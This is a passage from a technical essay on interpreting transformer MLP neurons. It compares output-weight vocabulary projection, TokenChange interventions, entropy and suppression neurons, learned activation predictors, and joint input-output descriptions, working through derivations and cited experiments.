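The second factor is the neuron's contribution. Geva and colleagues write its exponent as the product of a static score, e_t · w_out, which is the same for every text, and a dynamic coefficient, a, which is the same for every token. The static scores are the vocabulary projection of w_out, so a researcher can use them to rank the whole vocabulary without running the model.

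Only the differences between tokens' scores affect their probabilities, because the probabilities have to sum to one. A positive score therefore doesn't always increase a token's probability, although Geva and colleagues write that it does. The invented neuron from the first section scored 3 for *war* and 2.4 for *lawsuit*. If each token had a 50% chance before the neuron fired with an activation of 1, *lawsuit* would fall to about 35%, because *war* has the higher score.

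Geva and colleagues tested whether the rankings mean anything by sampling ten neurons per layer from two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked for patterns among each neuron's 30 top-scoring tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's list included *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *burgers* and *sushi*. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fit some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. So the rankings are meaningful, but most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fit no pattern the annotators could see. Geva and colleagues think the true share is higher, since people find it hard to spot patterns in rare words and word fragments without context.

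Their steering experiment is better evidence for the practical argument. They searched GPT-2's output weights for neurons that promote words like "safe" and "thank", picked ten by hand, and fixed their activations at 3. This didn't require looking at what made the neurons fire. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten neurons chosen automatically, by having a toxicity classifier grade their top tokens, reduced toxicity only to 52.7%. This suggests the choice of neurons mattered, although ten random neurons would have been a cleaner comparison.

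### Direct effect and total effect

The formula above ignores everything that happens after the neuron writes. To include the final normalization, write the last state of the stream as z = r + a·w_out, where r is everything that the rest of the model contributed. Normalization divides z by a number σ(z) that measures its overall size. (GPT-2 also subtracts the average entry, and most models apply learned gains, both of which one can absorb into W_U.) The logits are then

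W_U z / σ(z) = W_U r / σ(z) + (a / σ(z)) W_U w_out

The last term is the neuron's **direct effect**. At any one position, σ(z) is a single number, so it scales all of the neuron's token scores equally and doesn't change their order. Researchers therefore usually drop σ(z) and work with a·W_U·w_out, which Ferrando and colleagues call the neuron's direct logit attribution. They note that normalization is linear only if one holds σ constant. But σ depends on z, which includes the neuron's own output.

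The **total effect** is the change in the model's output when we change the activation and let everything downstream recompute:

total effect = F(a) − F(a₀)

Here F gives the logits for a chosen activation, and a₀ is a reference value, such as zero or the neuron's average. The choice of reference matters because, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, setting activations to zero can take a model outside the states it normally reaches. For a neuron in the last layer, the total effect differs from the direct effect only through σ. For an earlier neuron, later layers can also amplify its output, cancel it or transform it.

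### VocabProj and TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned these two quantities into procedures for writing descriptions. Both work for SAE features as well as neurons.

**VocabProj** approximates the direct effect. It applies the model's final normalization to w_out, multiplies the result by W_U and sorts the vocabulary by score. A language model then receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. The normalization acts on w_out alone, so it doesn't reproduce the σ(z) of any real text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose W_U over W_E after comparing how well the resulting descriptions of SAE features identified activating inputs, even though the method is meant to describe outputs.

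**TokenChange** estimates an average total effect:

1. Take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile, and record the model's logits at every position.
2. Clamp the neuron's activation to a chosen value m, and run the passages again.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, average the change in its logit over all positions and passages.
4. Give a language model the 20 tokens at each end of the resulting list, and have it write a description.

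Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal, because only TokenChange intervenes in the model. "Correlative" is too weak a label for VocabProj in the last layer, where the projection gives the neuron's direct effect exactly, apart from the normalization. In earlier layers, VocabProj assumes without checking that later layers leave the neuron's output mostly unchanged. As one would expect, it did worse in early layers when Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions against steered text.

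TokenChange doesn't need that assumption, but it forces the neuron to fire on random passages, where it might normally be inactive. If a neuron fires only in contracts and its effect depends on the surrounding legal language, TokenChange could miss the effect.

TokenChange also takes more computation than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest. They estimate that describing all the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B would take over a hundred times less computation with either VocabProj or TokenChange than with MaxAct. That is right for VocabProj. But MaxAct records every neuron in the same pass, so their sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens requires only 3.2 million tokens in total. TokenChange has to clamp one neuron at a time, so at 1,024 tokens for each of about 240,000 neurons, it would need roughly 245 million. TokenChange takes little computation for a few neurons, but for a whole model it takes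 less than MaxAct only if MaxAct uses a much larger corpus.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

A researcher can also learn something from the projection without naming any tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sorted neurons by the overall shape of their token scores. They used the variance, the kurtosis and the skew, which measures whether the outliers lie above or below the average:

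Skew(z) = average of ((z − μ)/σ)³

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, as in the earlier formula for kurtosis.

| Type of neuron | Shape of its token scores | Example in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Promotes whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Suppresses tokens containing an open parenthesis |
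| Partition | High variance | Promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the rest |

For example, if a neuron gives one token in a thousand a score of 1 and every other token 0, the skew is about 32. If the score is −1 instead of 1, the skew is about −32 and the kurtosis is the same. A neuron that gives half the vocabulary 1 and the other half −1 has no skew and a low kurtosis, but its variance is about a thousand times higher than in the first two cases.

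Gurnee and colleagues examined five GPT-2 medium models, each trained from a different random starting point. In all five, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer onward, but close to the end, suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them. This modifies Geva and colleagues' earlier finding that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

The suppression neurons are an especially good argument for examining outputs. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token does belong to that set. They guess that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many neurons promoting and suppressing years combine to give a well-calibrated estimate. Somebody who looked only at the activating inputs would see text that was about to mention a year, and could easily conclude that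 the neuron predicts years, when its output weights actually make them less likely.

These results are now partly of historical interest, because GPT-2 has plain, ungated neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same depth pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but Pythia's neurons are plain too. Gerstner and Schütze restate the categories in their work on gated neurons and note that all of them need a threshold, some adaptation, or both. The sign of the skew is one obvious problem, because flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together reverses a gated neuron's skew without changing its behavior. We therefore can't tell a gated prediction neuron from a gated suppression neuron by the output weights alone.

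### Entropy neurons

In the last layer of one GPT-2 medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no effect on any token's score. Training penalized large weights, so it should have shrunk this neuron's weights if the neuron did nothing.

They suspected that the neuron acts through σ. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, which gives the first an 88% chance if we ignore all other tokens. A neuron then writes a large vector in a direction that W_U maps to zero. This adds nothing directly to either logit, but it makes the stream longer. If σ doubles as a result, the logits halve to 2 and 1, and the first token's chance drops to 73%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. Gurnee and colleagues called such units entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution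 is.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mechanism in GPT-2 small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, both with σ free to change and with σ frozen. Freezing σ made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect, which remains when σ is frozen, was only a small fraction of the total.

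They also used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the 768-dimensional stream by how strongly W_U responds to them. The response is close to zero for roughly the last dozen directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The last two use gated neurons, so the finding isn't confined to older architectures.

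When GPT-2 small reads a passage for the second time, it becomes very confident about what comes next. Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first reading, and the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been holding the model's confidence down, which limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

VocabProj fails on these neurons without warning. It ranks tokens by score and returns the top 50 even when every score is close to zero, and the language model will probably still produce a description from them. Checking the size of the scores before ranking the tokens would catch the problem.

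TokenChange only partly fixes this. It runs the whole model, including the final normalization, so it detects that the logits change. But if logits of 4, 2 and −3 shrink to 2, 1 and −1.5, the changes are −2, −1 and +1.5. The most likely token falls the most, and the least likely one rises. When these changes are averaged over random passages, the list would probably show common tokens falling and rare tokens rising. A language model given that list would be more likely to write "promotes rare words" than "reduces confidence".

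Even an accurate list of token scores can be misleading. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia 410M whose output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. The neuron moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies in the training data, not further away as one would expect from the scores. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them corrects the excess.

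### Effects that pass through attention

Some neurons act mainly through their effect on later attention heads. When an attention head has nothing to contribute, it often puts all its attention on the first position of the text. In one GPT-2 medium model, the median head's output from that position is 19.4 times shorter than its average output from other positions, so this more or less switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that does this to a head in layer 5. The tokens that the neuron's w_out points toward don't reveal this function, but multiplying w_out by the attention head's weights does. TokenChange would pick up any resulting change in the logits, but that change depends on what the head would otherwise have written in each passage, so much of it could cancel out in the average.

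The most thorough study of this kind of effect concerns the image-and-text model CLIP, whose image half is a transformer with MLP neurons. Because the direct effects of its MLP layers barely vary from image to image, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed each neuron's output through the later attention heads instead. They call the result the neuron's **second-order effect**:

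Σ (a_i · A_{h,i}) · (P M_h w_out)

The sum runs over all later heads h and all positions i in the image. The first bracket, which depends on the image, multiplies the neuron's activation at position i by head h's attention to that position. The second bracket, which depends only on the weights, passes w_out through the head's matrix M_h and the model's output matrix P. The description is therefore still based on output weights, but it adds the step that VocabProj leaves out.

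Each neuron's second-order effect is significant on fewer than 2% of images, but together these effects are important. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of every neuron in layer 9 with their averages, the model's image classification accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages, which should remove every effect those neurons have, accuracy fell only to 52.3%.

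Removing more does less damage, which seems paradoxical. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for missing information. Later layers can compensate when the activations change, because they recompute their outputs, but not when only the second-order contributions change. TokenChange also lets later layers recompute, so it has the same problem and could understate what a neuron contributes. The total effect is still the right quantity for somebody who plans to delete the neurons, since self-repair will happen then too.

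CLIP's architecture makes direct effects less important than in language models. CLIP takes its final representation of an image from a single position, so a neuron that fires anywhere else can influence that representation only through attention. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so every neuron has a direct route to the logits wherever it fires. So we shouldn't assume that direct effects are negligible in language models, although they may well be for many neurons in early layers.

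### Neurons that subtract their output vector

The sign of the activation causes a more basic problem in gated neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B are mostly close to zero, with long positive and negative tails. In one neuron from layer 22, w_in · x is positive and negative equally often when the gate is open, so the neuron subtracts its output vector about as often as it adds it. If VocabProj put *war* at the top of such a neuron's list, "promotes *war*" would be wrong about half the time.

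VocabProj lists the tokens at both ends, but that helps only if the final description separates the two ends. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts.

Running TokenChange once doesn't help either, because clamping the activation to a positive m tests only one direction. That direction is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of w_in and w_out reverses the effect of clamping to +m. The size of the effect for a given m is also arbitrary, because it depends on how the weights are scaled.

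A better version of TokenChange would clamp the neuron twice, once to a strongly positive activation and once to a strongly negative one, with both values taken from real text, and produce a list for each. For a neuron in the last layer, the second list should be roughly the reverse of the first. For an earlier neuron, it could be quite different, because later layers may not respond in opposite ways to the two activations. Using two lists would correct the description of the neuron's effects, but finding out which texts produce which sign would still require the input weights or recordings of the neuron's activations.

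## The case for a learned predictor

Recordings of a neuron's activations show when it fires on real text and, in a gated neuron, with which sign. A learned predictor extends this to new inputs. If someone can use the description alone to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on new text, the description contains knowledge about the neuron; otherwise it's hard to see what the description is good for. So we should fit the description to predict the neuron's activations and score it on held-out inputs.

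A learned predictor has a measurable error, which weight-based descriptions don't come with. Vocabulary projection returns 50 tokens for any vector, including a random one, and a reader can't tell from the list how wrong the description is. A predictor can also take the text itself as input, whereas the neuron's own weights can't be applied to text directly.

### How much the top activations matter

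Oikarinen and Weng (2024) make this argument for image models in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They first measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. In ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, they treated each channel as a neuron and averaged its grid of activations into one number. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the model's loss and accuracy changed on each of 50,000 images. Then they added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

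| Share of images, highest activations first | Share of the channel's total effect | Effect per image, relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

(The last column divides the second by the first.)

Popular methods describe a neuron from its top 15 or top 100 images, so they ignore the inputs that produce over 98% of its effect. This is a serious problem for any description that claims to cover the neuron's role. However, the top images contribute little mainly because there are so few of them. Each of the top 15 matters almost nine times as much as an average image, so Oikarinen and Weng overstate their result when they call the impact "distributed quite evenly across all inputs". Their total also counts every small change in the loss, whether the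 channel was helping or hurting. The result may not carry over to language models, where a ReLU neuron that is exactly zero on most tokens has no effect on those tokens.

### Linear explanations over named concepts

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

a(x) ≈ Σ w_i P(c_i | x)

Here P(c_i | x) is the probability that concept c_i is present in image x. It comes either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image. A sparse regression over the whole concept set first selects promising concepts. A greedy search then adds them one at a time, trying the ten most heavily weighted candidates at each step, until the explanation has ten concepts or adding another no longer helps enough. The regression fits all activations equally, so a concept that accounts for many middling activations can be selected.

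One ResNet-50 neuron shows the benefit of a learned predictor. Its explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled, and the neuron does activate most strongly on snow scenes. It also responds more weakly to dog-like animals, which methods based on the top images missed.

A weighted sum can also represent how much more a neuron responds to one concept than to another, which a logical formula can't. *Compositional explanations*, an older format, join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. To turn them into predictions, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) computes "p OR q" as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If a neuron responds far more to snow than to dogs, "snow OR dog" still gives a score of 1 to any image that certainly contains either. But a logical formula is more accurate for a neuron that fires only when snow and a dog appear together. The formula multiplies the two probabilities and correctly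 predicts no response when one is missing, while a sum of separate concepts predicts half the response.

On held-out images, the SigLIP version reached an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations in ResNet-50, against 0.19 for the best earlier method. Oikarinen and Weng also tested real MLP neurons in the last blocks of two vision transformers and found correlations of 0.35 and 0.22. These are clear improvements, but a correlation of 0.38 means the prediction accounts for about 14% of the variance. The explanations were also scored by another SigLIP model, which may make the same errors as the one that produced them, but the ranking stayed the same with a scoring model from a different family.

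They then replaced each neuron's activation with the predicted one and measured how much the model's loss changed. The resulting *ablation score* is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the neuron's average. Linear explanations scored 0.073, and no earlier method scored much above 0.02.

The low ablation score is about what a correlation of 0.38 should give. If a prediction with correlation ρ is scaled as well as possible, its typical error is √(1 − ρ²) times the error from always guessing the average. If the loss increases in proportion to the error, the ablation score will be 1 − √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.074 for ResNet-50. This rough calculation would also explain why Oikarinen and Weng found a quadratic relationship between the two scores. The ablation score therefore adds little information here beyond the correlation.

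### Language models as simulators

A fixed list of concepts limits what a predictor can express. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) replaced the list with a plain-English description, from which a language model predicts the neuron's activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes their procedure. GPT-4 receives five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron fires strongly, along with the activations, and writes a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, receives only the explanation and a new text, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

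The procedure sets negative activations to zero before passing them to GPT-4. This loses little information in GPT-2 XL, the model that Bills and colleagues explained, because its neurons' activations hardly go below zero. In a gated neuron, it would erase every case where the neuron subtracts its output vector.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 explanations, about a third of a percent, scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add that scores fell with depth and dropped sharply in larger models. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147 when the test texts included both a neuron's top excerpts and random ones. Oikarinen and Weng note that most explanations had ablation scores close to zero on random text alone.

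A score may be low because the explanation is wrong, because the simulator uses it badly, or because the neuron has no short description. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators got better with size but remained worse than people. Bills and colleagues tested whether the neuron itself might be the problem by changing the unit instead of the explanation. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated activations, and repeated the cycle. The average score rose to 0.718. The procedure optimizes directions for this score, so a high value is partly built in, but it shows that GPT-4 can explain and simulate some directions well. The low scores for neurons therefore can't be due only to GPT-4 being bad at explaining and simulating.

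### Predictions from the current token

Bills and colleagues also ran simpler predictors for comparison. The most useful is a lookup table, which stores a neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary and predicts that average whenever the token appears. With enough data, no predictor that sees only the current token can have a lower squared error.

A simulator given a correct explanation can still predict activations less accurately than the table, which doesn't describe what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron's activation on "bank" is 4 when the text is about rivers and 0 otherwise, and each case makes up half the occurrences. The table always predicts 2, so its average squared error is 4. A simulator given the correct explanation, "river banks", predicts either 4 or 0, and its squared error is 16 whenever it misclassifies the context. It has to classify the context correctly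 more than 75% of the time to have a lower average error than the table.

The second baseline uses connection weights and needs no recordings. Code released by OpenAI computes these weights by projecting the neuron's input weights with W_E, including the gains of the layer normalization. This ignores everything that attention and earlier MLP layers have added to the residual stream, so the predictions should get worse in deeper layers. The lookup table also predicts from the current token alone, but it reflects how earlier layers have processed that token, so comparing the two baselines would show how much that processing matters.

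A third variant explains a neuron by the token that comes next. It suits neurons like the suppression neurons in GPT-2, which fire when the next token could plausibly be a year. The tokens they fire on may have little in common.

The differences between such baselines and a neuron's real behavior are also informative. Bills and colleagues credit comparisons with token baselines for many of their less trivial discoveries, including neurons that respond to similes. A lookup table can't capture a simile neuron, because "like" and "as" usually appear outside similes. OpenAI published the lookup tables and the strongest connection weights for individual neurons, so anyone can check whether an explanation improves on them.

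### Later predictors

Bills and colleagues prompted a general model to write the explanations and simulate the activations. Later systems fine-tuned dedicated models for these tasks. MaxAct++, the method compared with ROTATE on whole descriptions, also relies on a simulator. *NeuronScope* first separates a polysemantic neuron into several modes, then feeds the neuron's activations back to the language models that wrote a description and has them revise it. It reports significantly higher correlations than methods that write one description in a single pass.

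*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to explain SAE features, not neurons. Under simulator scoring, the trained models' explanations of held-out features could score higher than the reference labels. This suggests that existing labels are a poor substitute for the truth, although the models might also have learned phrasings that score well with the simulator. Models also explained their own features better than other models did.

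Oikarinen and Weng's test is now commonly used in vision. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine descriptions step by step, adopts it directly. *DUNE* (2026) allows one concept per unit, chooses it on one set of images, and uses a fitted weight to predict the activations on another set. For SAE features in language models, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline, so we should be careful about small differences between any of these methods.

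One such choice is whether to predict the neuron's pre-activation or its activation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a GELU neuron whose pre-activation averages −2.0, rises to between 3.5 and 3.9 on speech verbs such as "whispered", and falls to about −7 on "is" and "are". Including "is" and "are" makes a predictor of the pre-activation much more accurate. But GELU turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically zero, so the neuron writes almost nothing in either case, and a predictor of the activation could leave these words out with almost no loss of accuracy.

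### What a regression recovers from the neuron's own input

Some of what a predictor learns was already in the weights. The clearest case is a linear regression of a neuron's activation on its own input x. Suppose that x has a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the covariance between x and a well-behaved function g of x:

Cov(x, g(x)) = Σ E[∇g(x)]

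What follows is an original derivation from the lemma, and none of the works discussed so far reports it. For a plain neuron, g(x) = f(w_in · x + b), and its gradient is f′(w_in · x + b) w_in. Least-squares regression returns the coefficients β = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, a). Substituting the lemma cancels Σ:

β = E[f′(w_in · x + b)] w_in

The expectation is a single number, the average slope of f, so the regression returns a multiple of the input weights no matter how the coordinates of x are correlated. A researcher who collected millions of activations for this regression would recover a vector that was already stored in the model.

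The invented neuron from the first section has w_in = (2, 0, 0) and b = −1. If its three inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, it fires 31% of the time. The slope of ReLU is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise, so β is about 0.31 × w_in, or (0.62, 0, 0). β therefore has the same direction as w_in. The regression's predictions still correlate only 0.75 with the activations, because a straight line can't reproduce the flat part of ReLU. A mediocre held-out score therefore doesn't prove that a predictor has misidentified what the neuron reads.

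Gated neurons are less forgiving. Write u = w_gate · x and v = w_in · x, so that a = f(u)v. The same steps give

β = E[f′(u)v] w_gate + E[f(u)] w_in

If u and v are independent and v has mean zero, the first expectation is E[f′(u)] · E[v] = 0, and only the multiple of w_in remains. The regression misses the gate completely, even though the gate determines whether the neuron fires. In this case, if the gate function is ReLU and u and v have variance 1, the best linear prediction accounts for 1/π of the variance of the activation, about 32%. More data won't help, because the predictor needs terms that multiply one reading by another, and the weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng contain none.

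Real residual streams aren't Gaussian. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that different corpora occupied separate regions of BERT's activation space, which a single Gaussian can't describe. When the activations aren't Gaussian, the coefficients can point in a different direction from w_in and can change with the corpus. These differences are no reason to prefer the coefficients, since anyone who can record x can also read w_in exactly.

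Much the same holds for regression on SAE features. Substituting a residual-stream SAE's approximation of x, with constant term b_dec, gives

w_in · x ≈ w_in · b_dec + Σ f_i(x)(w_in · d_i)

Each feature's coefficient in the pre-activation is the dot product w_in · d_i, which can be computed without recordings. Fitting a regression on real text is still useful because it will drop features that have large dot products but are rarely active, and it can compensate for parts of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

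A predictor adds the most when its inputs are far from x. Multiplying weights can't connect a description like "dog-like animals" or "similes" to a neuron in a middle layer. To learn which texts produce the x that the neuron responds to, we have to run the earlier layers on some texts, and a predictor is a compact record of the results.

### Filters and patterns

Even exact input weights are easy to misread. Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguished the weights that detect a signal, usually called the *filter*, from the trace that the signal leaves in the data, usually called the *pattern*. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies this distinction to SAEs.

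Take a stream with two coordinates, and let s measure how legal a text is and d how formal its style is. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Suppose the stream is

x = (s + d, d)

A neuron with w_in = (1, −1) computes (s + d) − d = s, so it detects legal content perfectly. The −1 only cancels the formality in the first coordinate. Adding a unit of formality raises both coordinates by one and leaves w_in · x unchanged. Someone looking at the weights alone might misread the −1 as a response to informal language.

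To find the pattern, we multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of x. The first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

Σ w_in = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0)

This is how s appears in the data, where a more legal text has a higher first coordinate and, on average, an unchanged second one. The filter describes what the neuron computes from x, while the pattern describes how texts with a high activation differ from other texts.

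Stein's lemma implies that, for a Gaussian x and a plain neuron, the covariance between x and the activation is a multiple of Σw_in, the pattern. Regression then multiplies by Σ⁻¹ and recovers the filter. A MaxAct summary is closer to the pattern, while projecting w_in onto tokens describes the filter, so two descriptions of the same neuron's inputs can differ without either being wrong. Learned predictors can differ in the same way. Correlating the neuron with one concept at a time gives something like the pattern, while fitting all the concepts together gives something like the filter.

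### Encoders and decoders

In Jørgensen and Hansen's account, an SAE's encoder is a detector, so its weights needn't represent the features cleanly, while its decoder is generative, so its directions represent them better. In the example above, the filter (1, −1) detects perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the pattern (1, 0) is only 0.71. If formality had entered the first coordinate 1.44 times as strongly, the filter would have been (1, −1.44) and the cosine similarity 0.57.

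Some measured cosines are between 0.5 and 0.6, but the value varies by model and layer. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found an average of 0.57 between the encoder and decoder directions of the same feature. They trained their SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, not on a language model's residual stream. The similarity was lower for features that resemble other features, as expected, because an encoder must subtract what similar features share to tell them apart. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for an SAE on Gemma-2-9B, with about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for Llama-3.1-8B. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls the mismatch between encoder and decoder directions natural and necessary.

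The gap can also be a fault. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAE features whose decoder direction is correct but whose encoder almost never activates them, because the SAE keeps only the strongest few features on each input and others are usually stronger. Comparing decoder directions can't reveal this, and the paper concludes that only an intervention can.

Training pushes an SAE's decoder to reconstruct the vector that the encoder takes as input, so the decoder direction approximates the pattern that the encoder detects. A neuron's output weights, w_out, can't be treated as a decoder in this way, because training doesn't push them to reconstruct the neuron's input x. The neuron is instead useful because it adds something that wasn't already there.

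The invented neuron reads "business" through w_in = (2, 0, 0) and writes "conflict" through w_out = (0, 3, 0). If business and conflict each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 in the text, the pattern is Σw_in = (2, 1, 0), or business with some conflict. This vector differs from both w_in and w_out, and estimating it requires data. A low cosine between a neuron's input and output weights may mean that the neuron computes something new, whereas in an SAE it measures how much the direction that detects a feature differs from the direction that reconstructs it. Findings about whether an SAE feature's encoder or decoder gives better labels or better steering therefore have to be tested again on neurons.

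### When a correlated concept predicts the neuron

The main objection to learned predictors is that a concept can predict a neuron's activation without causing it. In the first section, the word "bidding" predicted the activation of a neuron that responded to business. OpenAI acknowledged that its own explanations describe correlations, so even high-scoring ones could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

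Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* how accurate a classifier can be when it relies on correlation alone. They studied *probes*, classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, which is the reverse of predicting a neuron from concepts. They first trained an ordinary probe to detect a concept, such as horses, in images. Then they collected images without horses that the probe had misclassified as containing them, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. The second probe's training data therefore included no correctly labeled horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Most of an ordinary probe's accuracy could therefore have come from scenery that often appears with the concept.

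One reply is to put the real cause among the candidates. If a regression includes both "business" and "bidding", and business alone drives the neuron, then bidding should get no weight, as long as both concepts are measured well. Suppose the neuron's activation equals the amount of business, with variance 1, and bidding has a correlation of 0.9 with it. A word count measures bidding exactly, but a language model's ratings of business contain as much noise as signal. The best-fitting weights are then 0.16 for business and 0.76 for bidding. Bidding gets almost five times the weight of business because it is easier to measure, and collecting more text of the same kind wouldn't change that. A preference for short explanations can make this worse by dropping business altogether.

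Ablation scoring can't distinguish the cause of a neuron's firing from a correlate either. It intervenes on the model downstream of the neuron, by replacing the activation with the predicted one. If the prediction is accurate, the replacement will do little damage, whether the prediction came from the cause or a correlate. To tell them apart, one has to change the text, as in the "bidding" example, and see whether the neuron still fires.

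A better reply is that whether the objection matters depends on what the predictor is for. A company that wants a warning whenever a certain neuron fires in its customer emails needs accurate predictions only on those emails, and a predictor that relies on a stable correlate can provide them. The objection matters when people apply the predictor to other text or treat it as an account of how the neuron works. In the first case, testing on a different corpus at least shows how much accuracy drops.

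Some correlational labels turn out to be causal. Jørgensen and Hansen labeled SAE features in Gemma-2-9B by matching how often each feature fired on Stack Exchange posts to the users' tags for those posts. When they forced the chosen features to be active, the model tended to write about the labeled topic, even if they had selected the features by the match alone. But an SAE's decoder, unlike a neuron's output weights, writes roughly what its encoder detects, so a label for the input has a good chance of fitting the output as well.

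The evidence on neurons is less favorable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had scored most highly. If an explanation is right, the neuron should fire on all the texts that mention the concept and on no others. Of the texts on which the neurons fired, 64% matched the explanation, and the neurons fired on only half of the texts that matched. The paper also changed the neurons' activations to test whether the model used them to represent the concept, and found little or no evidence that it did. Only the first result counts against the explanations as predictions of when a neuron fires.

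## The case for describing input and output together

A neuron turns one vector into another, so a description based only on its input weights or only on its output weights leaves out half of what the neuron does.

Let r be the direction for some concept, such as the word *again*. Suppose one plain neuron reads r and adds r, while another reads r and subtracts it. They fire on the same texts, so an input description gives them the same label, even though the first strengthens the prediction that *again* comes next and the second suppresses it. Two other neurons might both add r, one when r is already present and the other when it's absent. An output description gives these two the same label.

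The argument is even stronger for gated neurons. The sign of w_in or w_out means nothing alone, but flipping both together preserves the cosine between them. Whether a gated neuron strengthens or weakens what it reads therefore depends on both vectors and can't be determined from either one alone. A learned predictor doesn't capture this either, because it predicts only the activation.

### Trigger texts and the tokens that follow them

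*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) presents an early version of the joint view. It compares an MLP layer to a memory in which each neuron has a key (its input weights) and a value (its output weights). The key matches a pattern in the text, and the value promotes tokens that tend to follow that pattern. In the paper's illustration, a neuron fires on phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and it promotes *while*. We should expect its input and output descriptions to differ, because a language model predicts the next token rather than repeating the current one.

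They tested this on a 16-layer model with 65,536 ReLU neurons, trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they found the training text on which it fired most strongly. Then they checked whether the token that came next in that text was the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary projection of w_out. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

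That baseline is too easy to beat because it treats all of the roughly 270,000 tokens as equally likely, when the next token in real text is often a common one such as *the*. A fairer baseline would compare each neuron's top token with the text that triggers some other neuron. Still, Geva and colleagues found that the true next token tends to rank higher in the projection in later layers, so the link isn't limited to exact matches.

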